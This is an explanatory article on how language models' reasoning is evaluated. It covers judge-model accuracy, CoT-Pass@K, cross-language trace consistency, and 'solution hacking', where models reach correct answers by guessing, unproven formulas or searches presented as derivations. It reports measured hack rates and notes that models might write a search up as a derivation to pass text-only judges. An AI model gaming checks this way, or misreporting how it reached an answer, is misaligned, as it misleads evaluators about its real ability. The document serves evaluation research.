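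The step checks may also be too strict. Three of the judges matched human labels at least 91% of the time, but the judge for miscalculation matched them only 71% of the time. Because a solution must pass every check, the judges' errors also add up. If each of four judges independently rejected 5% of sound solutions, about 19% of sound solutions would fail. Errors on that scale could not explain a drop from 71.5% to 6.0%, though they make the exact figures uncertain.

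### How far newer models have closed the gap

Scores on olympiad proofs rose quickly after these studies. In July 2025, IMO officials gave proofs by a Google DeepMind system 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model (Dawn, 2025). The IMO's president said graders found Google DeepMind's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow."

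The model MiniMax M3 scored 36 out of 42 (86%) on the 2026 USAMO, according to LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*. The best model in *Proof or Bluff?* had scored 30% a year earlier, on different problems. Human experts graded the 2025 proofs, whereas two judge models graded the 2026 proofs against a human-written marking scheme, and the lower score counted. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues found that none of the 20 judge models they tested agreed with experts as closely as experts agreed with each other. Even so, grading differences are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 30% to 86%.

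A high total score does not show how many proofs are sound. Six almost correct proofs worth 6 points each would total 36, as would five perfect proofs and one worth a single point. A proof score also does not measure how often the same model reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning when it is not asked for a proof. In 2026, Yeadon and colleagues still found a flawed reasoning trace behind 24 of 154 correct answers to physics questions.

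The gap also appears on harder problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which expert graders met at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs. They accepted proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, as many mathematics journals do. Some proofs were so close to this cutoff that the final scores were slightly uncertain.

### Counting an attempt only if its path is sound

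The more attempts a model has, the more likely it is to reach a correct answer by luck. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts has a correct final answer, and researchers use it to estimate which problems a model can solve. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time but has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

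How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning matters for a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones that passed. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way do better than their base models (the same models before this training) on a single attempt, but that the base models catch up and overtake them as the number of attempts per problem, k, grows. They suggested that the training adds no new reasoning and only makes a model more likely to use good solution paths it already had.

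Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that many of the base models' extra successes could be right answers with bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the path and the answer are correct. Suppose a model makes n attempts, of which r have the right answer and d have both the right answer and a correct path. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

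pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

If 4 of 16 attempts have the right answer and only one of those reached it by correct reasoning, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with verifiable rewards. The base model again caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems. The base model's apparent advantage on the AIME at large k therefore came from answers without correct reasoning, and the comparison no longer supports the view that training merely narrows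 what a model can do. However, it covers only one pair of models.

The researchers also explain why rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's paths are sound, and that 90% of the sound paths and 30% of the unsound ones reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.48. Sound paths average 0.42 more than this and unsound paths 0.18 less, so training favors sound paths overall. The argument fails if unsound paths reach the right answer as often as sound ones. Even when it holds, an unsound path that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one that does. When the researchers repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but many of those correct answers still came from flawed solutions.

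These findings depend on a judge model with 8 billion parameters to decide whether each path was correct. The researchers had it check each path several times and reported results under three rules, which required a path to pass at least one check, most checks or every check. They also checked some of its decisions by hand. Repeated checks reduce the effect of random mistakes but not consistent ones. For example, if the judge tended to reject brief solutions as incomplete, a base model that writes brief solutions could be at a disadvantage under all three rules.

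A judge's mistakes also matter more when k is large. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by an unsound path in 50 of its 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts each with 5% probability. The judge then has a 92% chance of accepting at least one, which is enough for the problem to count as solved at k = 1,024. Evaluators making claims about large k should therefore read the accepted solutions to any problem where only a few passed.

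The dispute has continued into 2026. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and found that it could no longer solve some problems its base model had solved only occasionally. Zhou focuses on problems that the base model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts, or a success rate of at least 0.2% per attempt. An attempt counts as correct if an automatic verifier accepts it. At success rates this low, some of the lost solutions could have been lucky answers. Applying CoT-Pass@K to those problems would help show how many.

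### Reasoning and answers in six languages

Outside mathematics, there is often no derivation to check, but an evaluator can still check whether a trace supports its answer. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, did this for about 65,000 traces by six models, on four-option questions about subjects such as history and government. They translated the non-English traces into English, removed the final answer and had a judge model infer which option the remaining text supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent with its answer if the judge found that it supported a different option or none.

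Among correct answers, 0.6% to 2.0% of the English traces were inconsistent, depending on the model, compared with 6.3% to 8.9% of the Korean ones. Korean was the only clear outlier. The rates for Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian were all below 3%, close to those for English and Spanish. When incorrect answers are included, the researchers report that inconsistency is at least twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts.

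Translation errors might explain part of the Korean result. The researchers describe a check by a native speaker only for Spanish, where 2 of 30 translations contained errors. The judge is a larger source of uncertainty. On 24 traces where two human annotators agreed about which answer the text supported, the judge chose their answer only 62.5% of the time. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the exact rates, but only if the judge is equally reliable in each language.

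The low English rates may also understate how often the reasoning is faulty, because a trace passes this test if it supports the model's answer, even if its facts are wrong. A model can therefore pass by guessing an option and then arguing for it. At the 88% accuracy typical of these models in English, the guessing formula gives an unsound share of about 4.5%, which is higher than the inconsistency rate for any of the six models.

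### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | Problems | What counts as a fault | Correct answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Grade-school word problems | A wrong step | 3.4–19.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Grade-school to olympiad | An error or a serious omission | 3.5–51.8% |
| *Brains vs. Bytes*, 2025 | IMO shortlist | Anything short of a fully correct solution | 86–100% |
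| Sheng and colleagues, 2025 | Olympiad-level inequalities | Failing any of four step checks | 43–92% (four models above) |
| Ovalle and colleagues, 2025 | Four-option factual questions | A trace that does not support the answer | 0.6–8.9% |

The measured rate of faulty reasoning can vary several-fold with the definition of a fault, even for the same solutions. One of Uesato and colleagues' error rates quadrupled when they counted errors marked by either rater instead of only those marked by both. Across all the models' solutions on IneqMath, an average of 6.8% had a miscalculation and 85.0% had a logical gap, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed most of the faulty solutions.

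Problem difficulty has a similarly large effect. In ProcessBench, the share of correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning rises from 3.5% to 51.8% as problems get harder. This effect also depends on how faulty reasoning is defined, because harder problems need more justification and so leave more room for omissions.

The answer format matters less than the guessing formula would suggest, at least for olympiad problems. In IneqMath, the average unsound share was slightly higher on bound problems (about 91%) than on relation problems (about 86%). Blind guessing should produce the opposite pattern, because relation problems offer six options, while bound problems require an exact constant that is almost impossible to hit at random. The models probably found many of the constants by trying special cases, as in the example with a = b = 1.

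The effect of a newer model is harder to isolate. On IneqMath, the share of correct answers that rested on unsound reasoning was half as large for OpenAI's o3 as for the older o1, but o3 also answered fewer problems correctly, and those may have been the easier ones. Differences in difficulty may also have contributed to the leveling-off of trace error that Xia and colleagues found among more accurate models. An evaluator can separate the effect of the model from that of difficulty by comparing the old and new models only on problems that both answer correctly.

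## When is a shortcut a legitimate method?

A shortcut is any way of reaching the answer that takes less work than the method the examiner expected. Whether it is legitimate depends partly on what the examiner wanted to find out, because a solution can establish its answer without using the skill being tested. A pupil who uses a calculator in a long division test gets a reliable answer, but the examiner doesn't learn whether the pupil can divide. The same calculator would be fine in a physics exam, where long division isn't the skill being tested.

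### A definition of solution hacking

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish legitimate methods from hacks in language models' solutions. For a question q, the targeted capability C(q) is the ability the question is supposed to measure, and M(q) is the set of methods that experts in the field accept as legitimate ways of using that ability. M(q) can include methods that differ from the reference solution. A solution is a hack if it has the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces C(q) with a shortcut that is outside M(q) and does not independently establish the answer.

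The researchers turn the definition into three tests:

- **Targeted crux:** the shortcut replaces an essential step that the question is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
- **Capability bypass:** the shortcut replaces the targeted capability instead of using it in an unexpected way.
- **Derivational support:** the reasoning shows only that a candidate answer fits some of the conditions, not that it is the answer.

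One example from Ren and colleagues is a chemistry question about a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not ruled them out. In a similar question about another metal salt, a model used the data to derive an equation relating the mass of the metal to that of the rest of the compound. It then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Both models tested candidates, but Ren and colleagues count only the thallium solution as a hack.

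They make the same kind of distinction for other techniques:

| Technique | Hack | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | Guessing an answer and checking that it fits, without excluding others | Testing candidates where this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive |
| Using a known formula | Asserting a formula at the step where the solver should derive it | Citing an established theorem and applying it correctly |
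| Looking at cases | Drawing a general conclusion from a few cases | Covering every relevant case, or proving the general claim |
| Computing numerically | Searching for a number where the question calls for a derivation | Checking a result that the solver has already derived |
| Simplifying | Silently dropping a condition and solving an easier problem | Stating and justifying an approximation that the task allows |

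*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) makes a similar distinction for references. It treats a wrong detail in a citation as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the intended work, but as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.

Solution hacking overlaps with ordinary faulty reasoning. Ren and colleagues ran a ProcessBench-style checker, which looks for wrong steps, on 226 correct answers. It found an error in 85% of the hacked solutions but also in 53% of the clean ones, so it could not reliably tell them apart. The researchers emphasize the hacks in which it found no error, since a numerical search can be free of errors and still avoid the analysis under test. But because the checker found errors in 85% of the hacks, most of them probably have something wrong besides the choice of method.

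### A search that proves its answer

In the main mathematical example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. The model calculated that the sixth root of N is about 200,162.3, so the primes had to be close to that. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one product equaled N. Ren and colleagues conclude that the solution meets all three criteria for a hack, partly because the model checked only that its candidate matched the product.

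However, matching the product is enough, because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. If six primes multiply to N, no other six primes can.

A smaller version of the problem asks for three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001. The cube root of 1,001 is just over 10, and it must lie between the smallest and largest of the three primes. Only two runs of consecutive primes fit, 5 × 7 × 11 = 385 and 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, so the answer is 7, 11 and 13, and no further proof is needed. With six primes, the same argument leaves at most five runs to try.

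So if the model tested primality correctly, its solution establishes the answer. The only remaining objection is that the search bypassed what Ren and colleagues call the intended number-theoretic derivation. Their account of the example doesn't say what that derivation is, and most solvers would probably start from the sixth root too. The search would also work on much larger numbers. Primes near 50-digit numbers are about 115 apart on average, so a computer could still find six consecutive ones. A model that solves this problem by searching will probably solve similar problems, provided it can still test for primes.

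Another of their examples is much easier to accept as a hack, because the shortcut leaves the answer unproven whatever skill the question was supposed to test. A model had to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. From the tenth term, 16, it guessed that the nth term is n times a constant of about 1.6, rounded down, and it chose the golden ratio, 1.618…, because it fitted. But 1.6 gives the same first twelve terms, and only at the thirteenth does it give 20 instead of 21. Checking more terms would exclude 1.6 but not every other number close to the golden ratio.

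### Who decides what a question tests

The six-primes problem, as Ren and colleagues describe it, contains no instruction to avoid searching. In their main experiment, they asked models only to solve each problem step by step and show their full reasoning. The judge models that looked for hacks saw the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer. They were told that solvers were expected to give a principled derivation, as an expert would. The judges therefore had to work out C(q) and M(q) from the wording of the problem.

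That instruction doesn't suit every question. An early version of the audit flagged 75.5% of solutions to a set of knowledge questions, where remembering the answer is the intended method. Ren and colleagues advise against using the audit on such questions.

English exam boards tell examiners to credit any valid method, so a pupil who found the six primes by searching would presumably get full marks. An examiner who wants to see a particular method can ask for it in the question or restrict the tools pupils may use.

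Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, argues in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* that models should not have a Python tool when tested on the AIME, because the competition's problems are meant to be solved by hand. One 2025 problem is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, few enough for a short program to count the ones that qualify. The answer would be correct, but it would demonstrate programming ability rather than the number theory a contestant would need. Without the tool, the model can't take this shortcut, so graders don't have to check the written solution for it.

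A problem's author may not know all the legitimate ways to solve it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before. A preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A researcher who found the same preprint would have done a good literature search. In Ren and colleagues' table, citing an established result is legitimate, but asserting a formula that the solver should derive is not, and experts could reasonably disagree about which of these the model did.

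### Hack rates by difficulty

To measure how common solution hacking is, Ren and colleagues had a judge model examine solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They then chose 300 solutions, 107 that the judge had flagged as hacks and 193 that it had not, and gave them to 21 experts with PhDs in the three subjects. Each solution went to one expert, who labeled it without knowing the judge's verdict and then reviewed the label. The experts considered 35.2% of the solutions to be hacks, with the share ranging from 26.5% in physics to 45.9% in mathematics.

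The researchers used 180 of these labels to refine a panel of three judge models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The panel flags a solution if at least two of the models classify it as a hack. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three produced the solution, both of the others must classify it as a hack. The panel's verdicts matched the experts' on 75.4% of the labeled solutions.

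The panel then judged 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. For comparison, it judged 603 solutions to textbook and easy competition problems.

| Problems | Solutions flagged, all models | Solutions flagged, strongest current models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
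| HLE | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The last column is a better guide to the effect of difficulty, because the figures for the easy set cover only leading models, while the first column's figures for harder problems also include weak ones such as GPT-4.1, which hacks far more often. Even among the strongest models, the hacking rate rises steeply with difficulty.

These rates include wrong answers, although the definition of a hack requires a correct answer. They measure how often models take shortcuts, not what share of their correct answers used shortcuts. For Claude Opus 4.8, the panel flagged 38.2% of all solutions but 23.7% of correct ones.

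Ren and colleagues report an overall rate of 33.2% for the harder problems. That matches the average for the six models in their original run, but the average for all eleven models is 28.6%. The overall rate therefore seems to leave out the five models they added later, most of which had lower rates.

The most common type of shortcut varied by subject. Physics hacks were mostly guessed formulas (66%), and chemistry hacks were mostly guessed answers (60%), as with the thallium salt. In one physics problem, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, but it got stuck, recalled that the shape is a parabola and added a two-line justification. Searching and extrapolating from patterns made up about a quarter of hacks in mathematics but were rare in the other two subjects. These shares are rough because the first judge and the experts often disagreed about the type of shortcut, even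 when they agreed that a solution was a hack.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues propose derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of problems on which the answer is correct and the solution is not a hack. If h is the share of correct answers that are hacks:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − h)

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42.0% of the problems correctly, and the panel flagged 21.2% of those correct answers as reached by a shortcut. Its derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts only the unflagged correct answers, is 42.0% × 0.788 = 33.1%.

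| Model | Accuracy (rank) | Correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% (1) | 21.0% | 38.0% (3) |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% (2) | 11.0% | 41.7% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% (3) | 23.9% | 34.8% (5) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% (4) | 17.8% | 37.5% (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% (5) | 8.2% | 40.4% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% (6) | 21.2% | 33.1% (6) |
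| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% (11) | 44.1% | 5.7% (11) |

The adjustment changes the order only among the top five models, whose accuracies are within about four points of each other. Gemini's rise from fifth to second may be partly due to the panel's voting rule. Because Gemini is one of the three judges, both of the others had to agree to flag its solutions, while two votes out of three were enough to flag GPT-5.5's. The same two-of-three rule applied to Kimi-K3, so it does not explain why Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5 changed places.

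Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of the same model, using a single judge from outside each family. The hack rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among Claude Opus models, it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for version 4.8, which was also less accurate than 4.7. Newer versions usually take fewer shortcuts, but an evaluator can't assume that the next one will.

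### Are the rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds, because the panel misses hacks more often than it flags clean solutions. Among the labeled solutions, it missed 40 of 103 hacks (39%) and flagged 32 of 190 clean ones (17%). Its hack rate was therefore 32.4%, slightly below the experts' 35.2%.

Whether misses outnumber false flags depends on how common hacks are. If t is the true hack rate, and the panel makes the same errors everywhere, it will report:

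reported rate = 0.61t + 0.17(1 − t)

| True hack rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% |

If the true hack rate is below about 30%, the panel would report too many hacks. Several of the rates that Ren and colleagues report are in that range.

But the panel can't be wrongly flagging the same share of clean solutions everywhere. If it always flagged 17% of them, it could never report a rate below 17%, yet it flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems. The choice of the 300 solutions probably explains some of the difference. The researchers deliberately included many that the first judge had flagged, and the experts considered over a third of those clean. Clean solutions that look like hacks were therefore more common in the sample than elsewhere.

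Ren and colleagues also report hack rates corrected for this. They used the expert labels to find what share of the first judge's flagged solutions were really hacks, and what share of its unflagged solutions were. They then applied both shares to the judge's verdicts on a larger set of solutions by three strong models. The estimated hack rate rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

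This is better evidence of an undercount, but it applies only to the first judge and those three models. Across the three subjects, 62.6% of flagged solutions and 20.7% of unflagged ones were hacks. Correcting for those shares raises reported rates below about 36% and lowers those above it. A reported rate of 60%, like GPT-4.1's, would fall to 46%, while the 2.2% reported on easy problems would rise to about 22%, which is hard to believe for problems that models answered correctly 89% of the time. The reported rates for strong models on hard problems are therefore probably too low, but the labels don't support the same claim for weak models or easy problems.

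If the hack rate is a lower bound, derivation-adjusted accuracy is an upper bound, because undercounting hacks makes that accuracy too high. Ren and colleagues, however, call both figures lower bounds.

### What happens when shortcuts are forbidden

If a model takes a shortcut on a problem that it could also solve properly, forbidding the shortcut should lead to a proper solution. Ren and colleagues tested this with the three models on the panel, using competition and HLE problems. They wrote four prompts:

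- The ban-list prompt names the forbidden shortcuts, such as numerical search and guessing a formula.
- The necessity prompt gives no credit unless the reasoning proves that the answer is the only possible one.
- The guardrail prompt has a similar rule but allows a search if that is the intended method and the model shows that it covers every case.
- The pre-commit prompt makes the model name the technique the problem tests before it starts, then label each key step as derived or guessed.

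All four let the model abstain by writing that it could not solve the problem rigorously. Without that option, a model might hide its shortcuts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Abstentions | Solutions flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 0% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Ban-list | 38.3% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 34.8% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 16.5% | 9.6% | 34.1% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
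| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 22.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |

With the first three anti-shortcut prompts, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points but derivation-adjusted accuracy barely changed, so most of the lost points had come from flagged shortcuts.

On competition mathematics, derivation-adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% with the necessity prompt, which suggests that the models could derive some of the answers they had been reaching by shortcuts. On competition chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% with the guardrail prompt, but this is a difference of only five solutions out of 42. It stayed flat on the frontier problems from HLE, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the models had little real ability to derive those answers.

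The pre-commit prompt, the strictest one, also prevented some sound solutions. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4, so about two-fifths of the loss came from solutions that the panel would have accepted. Claude Opus 4.7's derivation-adjusted accuracy fell the most, from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's fell only from 43.2% to 42.6%.

A model that abstains may be unable to derive the answer, or it may be cautious about claiming rigor. The fall in flagged solutions is also ambiguous, because the judges see only the text, and a model could search as before and then write the result up as a derivation. The researchers also based the prompts and the judges' instructions on the same expert labels, so the prompts tell models which features to avoid.

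Forbidding brute force may not reduce accuracy on easier problems. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested models on 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles from the website Braingle. In one prompt, they warned the models that unnecessary brute force, guess-and-check or code would receive no credit. OpenAI's o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematics puzzles both with and without this warning, although the share of its solutions that used brute force fell from 13.0% to 6.3%. o3 could probably solve at least some of these puzzles either with or without brute force.

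### The case for brute force and guessing

Han and colleagues define brute force as a simple, exhaustive search. They consider it less sophisticated than a creative solution, which uses an insight to reduce the work, because brute force fails when there are too many possibilities to try. For them, finding a shortcut is a sign of creativity, which is almost the opposite of how Ren and colleagues use the word "shortcut".

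One of their puzzles shows what each method can establish. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts, but if Sandy gave Sue the same sum, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

Let S be Sandy's amount and U be Sue's. The two transfers give

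(U − S)/2 = (2S − U)/3, so 5U = 7S

So U = 7k and S = 5k for some whole number k. Since U is at most a million, k is at most 142,857. A computer can try every k and find that only U = 538,461 and S = 384,615 fit the clue about the digits. When o3 had no warning against brute force, it found the 7-to-5 ratio and then reported that "a direct check" gives this unique solution.

With the warning, o3 used algebra instead. It wrote Sue's amount as a first digit d followed by the remaining digits R. If the amount has n digits, then U = d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R and S = 10R + d. Substituting these into 5U = 7S gives

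R = d(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)/65

For n = 6 and d = 5, R is 38,461, which gives the same answer. A person could do this by hand, and it explains where the number comes from. However, the printed solution goes straight to six digits without ruling out shorter amounts, which requires checking that 5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7 is not divisible by 13 for any n from 1 to 5. An actual search through every k would have covered those cases automatically, so brute force gives the more complete argument here. o3's first solution is weak because it reports the search without showing it.

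People also use brute force. o3 classified about 13% of the human solutions to the mathematics puzzles on Braingle as brute force. Without the warning, o3 used it roughly as often, though often on different puzzles. Mathematicians have also accepted it for major results. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by having a computer check more than a thousand configurations.

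Long calculations can also be legitimate when a shorter argument exists. Another AIME problem is to find where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated by 60° around the origin. Models typically write out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute and solve an equation of degree four. A clever contestant notices that the rotation has the same effect as a reflection, because the parabola is symmetrical, and only has to solve x² + √3x − 4 = 0. Epoch AI calls the long method a "grind" but says "Grinds are good, if you can get them." In its report on Grok 4, it points out that coordinates and calculus are meant to supplement the subtler arguments of classical geometry with something more rigorous and repeatable. Both solutions are sound proofs of the answer, so a preference for the short one is about elegance or insight.

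Guessing from examples is harder to defend as a complete solution, but it is an ordinary part of finding one. Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces that o3-mini-high, a 2025 model, produced on problems from FrontierMath. One called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" and said it showed a mathematician's curiosity in finding easy experiments that help with a problem. The mathematicians objected to what it did after experimenting. In one trace, it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without ever trying to prove it.

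Epoch AI says a model is "cheesing" when it essentially guesses the answer without doing all the intended reasoning. The mathematicians found cheesing in a substantial minority of the 13 traces with correct answers. A human mathematician who made the same conjecture would have made real progress but would still have to prove it.

An evaluator who only wants to predict how often a model will get similar problems right can treat good guessing as a useful ability and measure how often it works.

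### Questions that are hard to guess

Question writers can try to make shortcuts fail instead of judging methods. A question whose answer is a small whole number offers little protection against shortcuts. One problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks how many attempts a snail needs to guarantee that it can cross a board with hidden monsters, and the answer is 3. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model gave that answer in four out of ten attempts, each time with completely incorrect reasoning.

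Answers to FrontierMath's problems are much harder to guess. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which describes writing problems for the benchmark, says each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. The chance of guessing such a number at random is about one in 90 quintillion, so nobody has to read a proof to rule out a lucky guess.

A long answer doesn't prevent a model from guessing the formula that produces it, though. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the cubes of the first 200,000 whole numbers. The sums for the first one, two, three and four numbers are 1, 9, 36 and 100, which are the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10. Those are the sums of the numbers themselves, so the pattern suggests squaring the sum of 1 to 200,000:

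(200,000 × 200,001 / 2)² = 400,004,000,010,000,000,000

All 21 digits are correct, but four cases do not prove the rule. (A short program could also add up the cubes directly, which would establish the answer without any formula.)

Epoch AI saw Deep Think do something similar on a variant of a public FrontierMath sample problem. Sometimes the model recalled the formula from a 2020 paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. FrontierMath's private problems are supposed to resist this strategy, but Epoch AI considers models quite adept at it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls such safeguards "only partial defenses", because the benchmarks still don't check how a model reached its answer.

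Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the answer affects the hack rate, which was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas. Whole numbers may be easier to search for than formulas, but the benchmarks also differ in subject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer's form.

Under FrontierMath's current rules, models can run Python code and are graded only on the final answer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Computation is therefore a permitted method, and problem writers have to create problems that remain difficult for models that use it.

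A newer set of unsolved problems avoids most of the dispute about methods. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that these problems generally ask for a mathematical object that is too hard to find by brute force but that a program can check. A simple example is a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation. Substituting the numbers into the equation proves that they work, so it doesn't matter whether the model derived them, searched cleverly or guessed.

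This design works only for questions whose answers a program can check. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties but usually can't confirm that no such object exists. The design therefore favors constructions, especially in combinatorics and number theory, and excludes many important questions that require a proof. Epoch AI notes that AI may be especially well suited to the kind of problem included.

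## Can the reasoning be good when the answer is wrong?

An answer can fail to match the key because the solver slipped while using a sound method, because the solver had a misconception, or because the key is wrong. Final-answer accuracy counts all three as the same failure, but a solver who slipped will probably get a similar problem right, while one with a misconception will probably repeat the mistake. A faulty key is not evidence of weakness in the solver.

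### One slip, marked three ways

A theater has 12 rows of 14 seats and sells three-quarters of them at $5 each. How much money does the theater make from ticket sales? The solution has three steps: 12 × 14 = 168 seats, 168 × 3/4 = 126 tickets, and 126 × $5 = $630.

Suppose a solver writes 12 × 14 = 148, then correctly computes 148 × 3/4 = 111 and 111 × 5 = $555. An evaluator who checks only the final answer gives no credit. An evaluator who looks for the first false step finds it at step 1, with no correct steps before it. Follow-through marking gives credit for correct work that uses an earlier wrong value, so steps 2 and 3 both earn their marks.

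The table compares this solution with four others. In the last column, each step carries one mark for method and one for accuracy.

| Solution | Final answer | Steps before the first error | Follow-through, 1 mark per step | Follow-through, 2 marks per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, $630 | 1/1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 6/6 |
| Slip in step 1, $555 | 0/1 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Slip in step 3 (126 × 5 = 620) | 0/1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
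| Misconception in step 2 (168 ÷ 3/4 = 224), $1,120 | 0/1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/6 |
| Correct, but the key has $650 | 0/1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 6/6 |

Counting the steps before the first error penalizes an early slip much more than a late one, even though both solvers understood the problem equally well. Follow-through marking removes that difference. But with one mark per step, it gives the slip the same score as the misconception, in which the solver divides by three-quarters and gets more tickets sold than there are seats. Separate marks for method and accuracy distinguish the slip from the misconception.

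Graders can also disagree about whether a mistake is a slip. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a handwritten electromagnetism solution with a wrong substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the solution 4 out of 5, treating the substitution as a minor numerical error and crediting the later work. The human marker gave it 1, judging that the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

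A grader that does not follow a mistake through can be far too harsh. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader sometimes treated everything after a mislabeled point as unproven. It could also deduct marks twice for one conceptual error, reducing some partly correct proofs to 0 out of 7. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses "follow-through" in another sense. Its grading prompt tells a judge model to continue a student's reasoning to understand where it was heading, but to credit only what the student wrote.

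Slips can also come after the last step. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* tested models on chains of logical operations with unfamiliar names, where each operation turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. In chains at depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, all after verifiably correct reasoning. Slips are a greater danger in tasks that require hundreds of steps, since a single one may spoil the result.

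### Rules and grids in ConceptARC

In arithmetic, the written steps show whether the solver had the right method. Puzzles that ask the solver to discover a rule need a different kind of evidence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) got this evidence by asking models to state the rule along with the answer.

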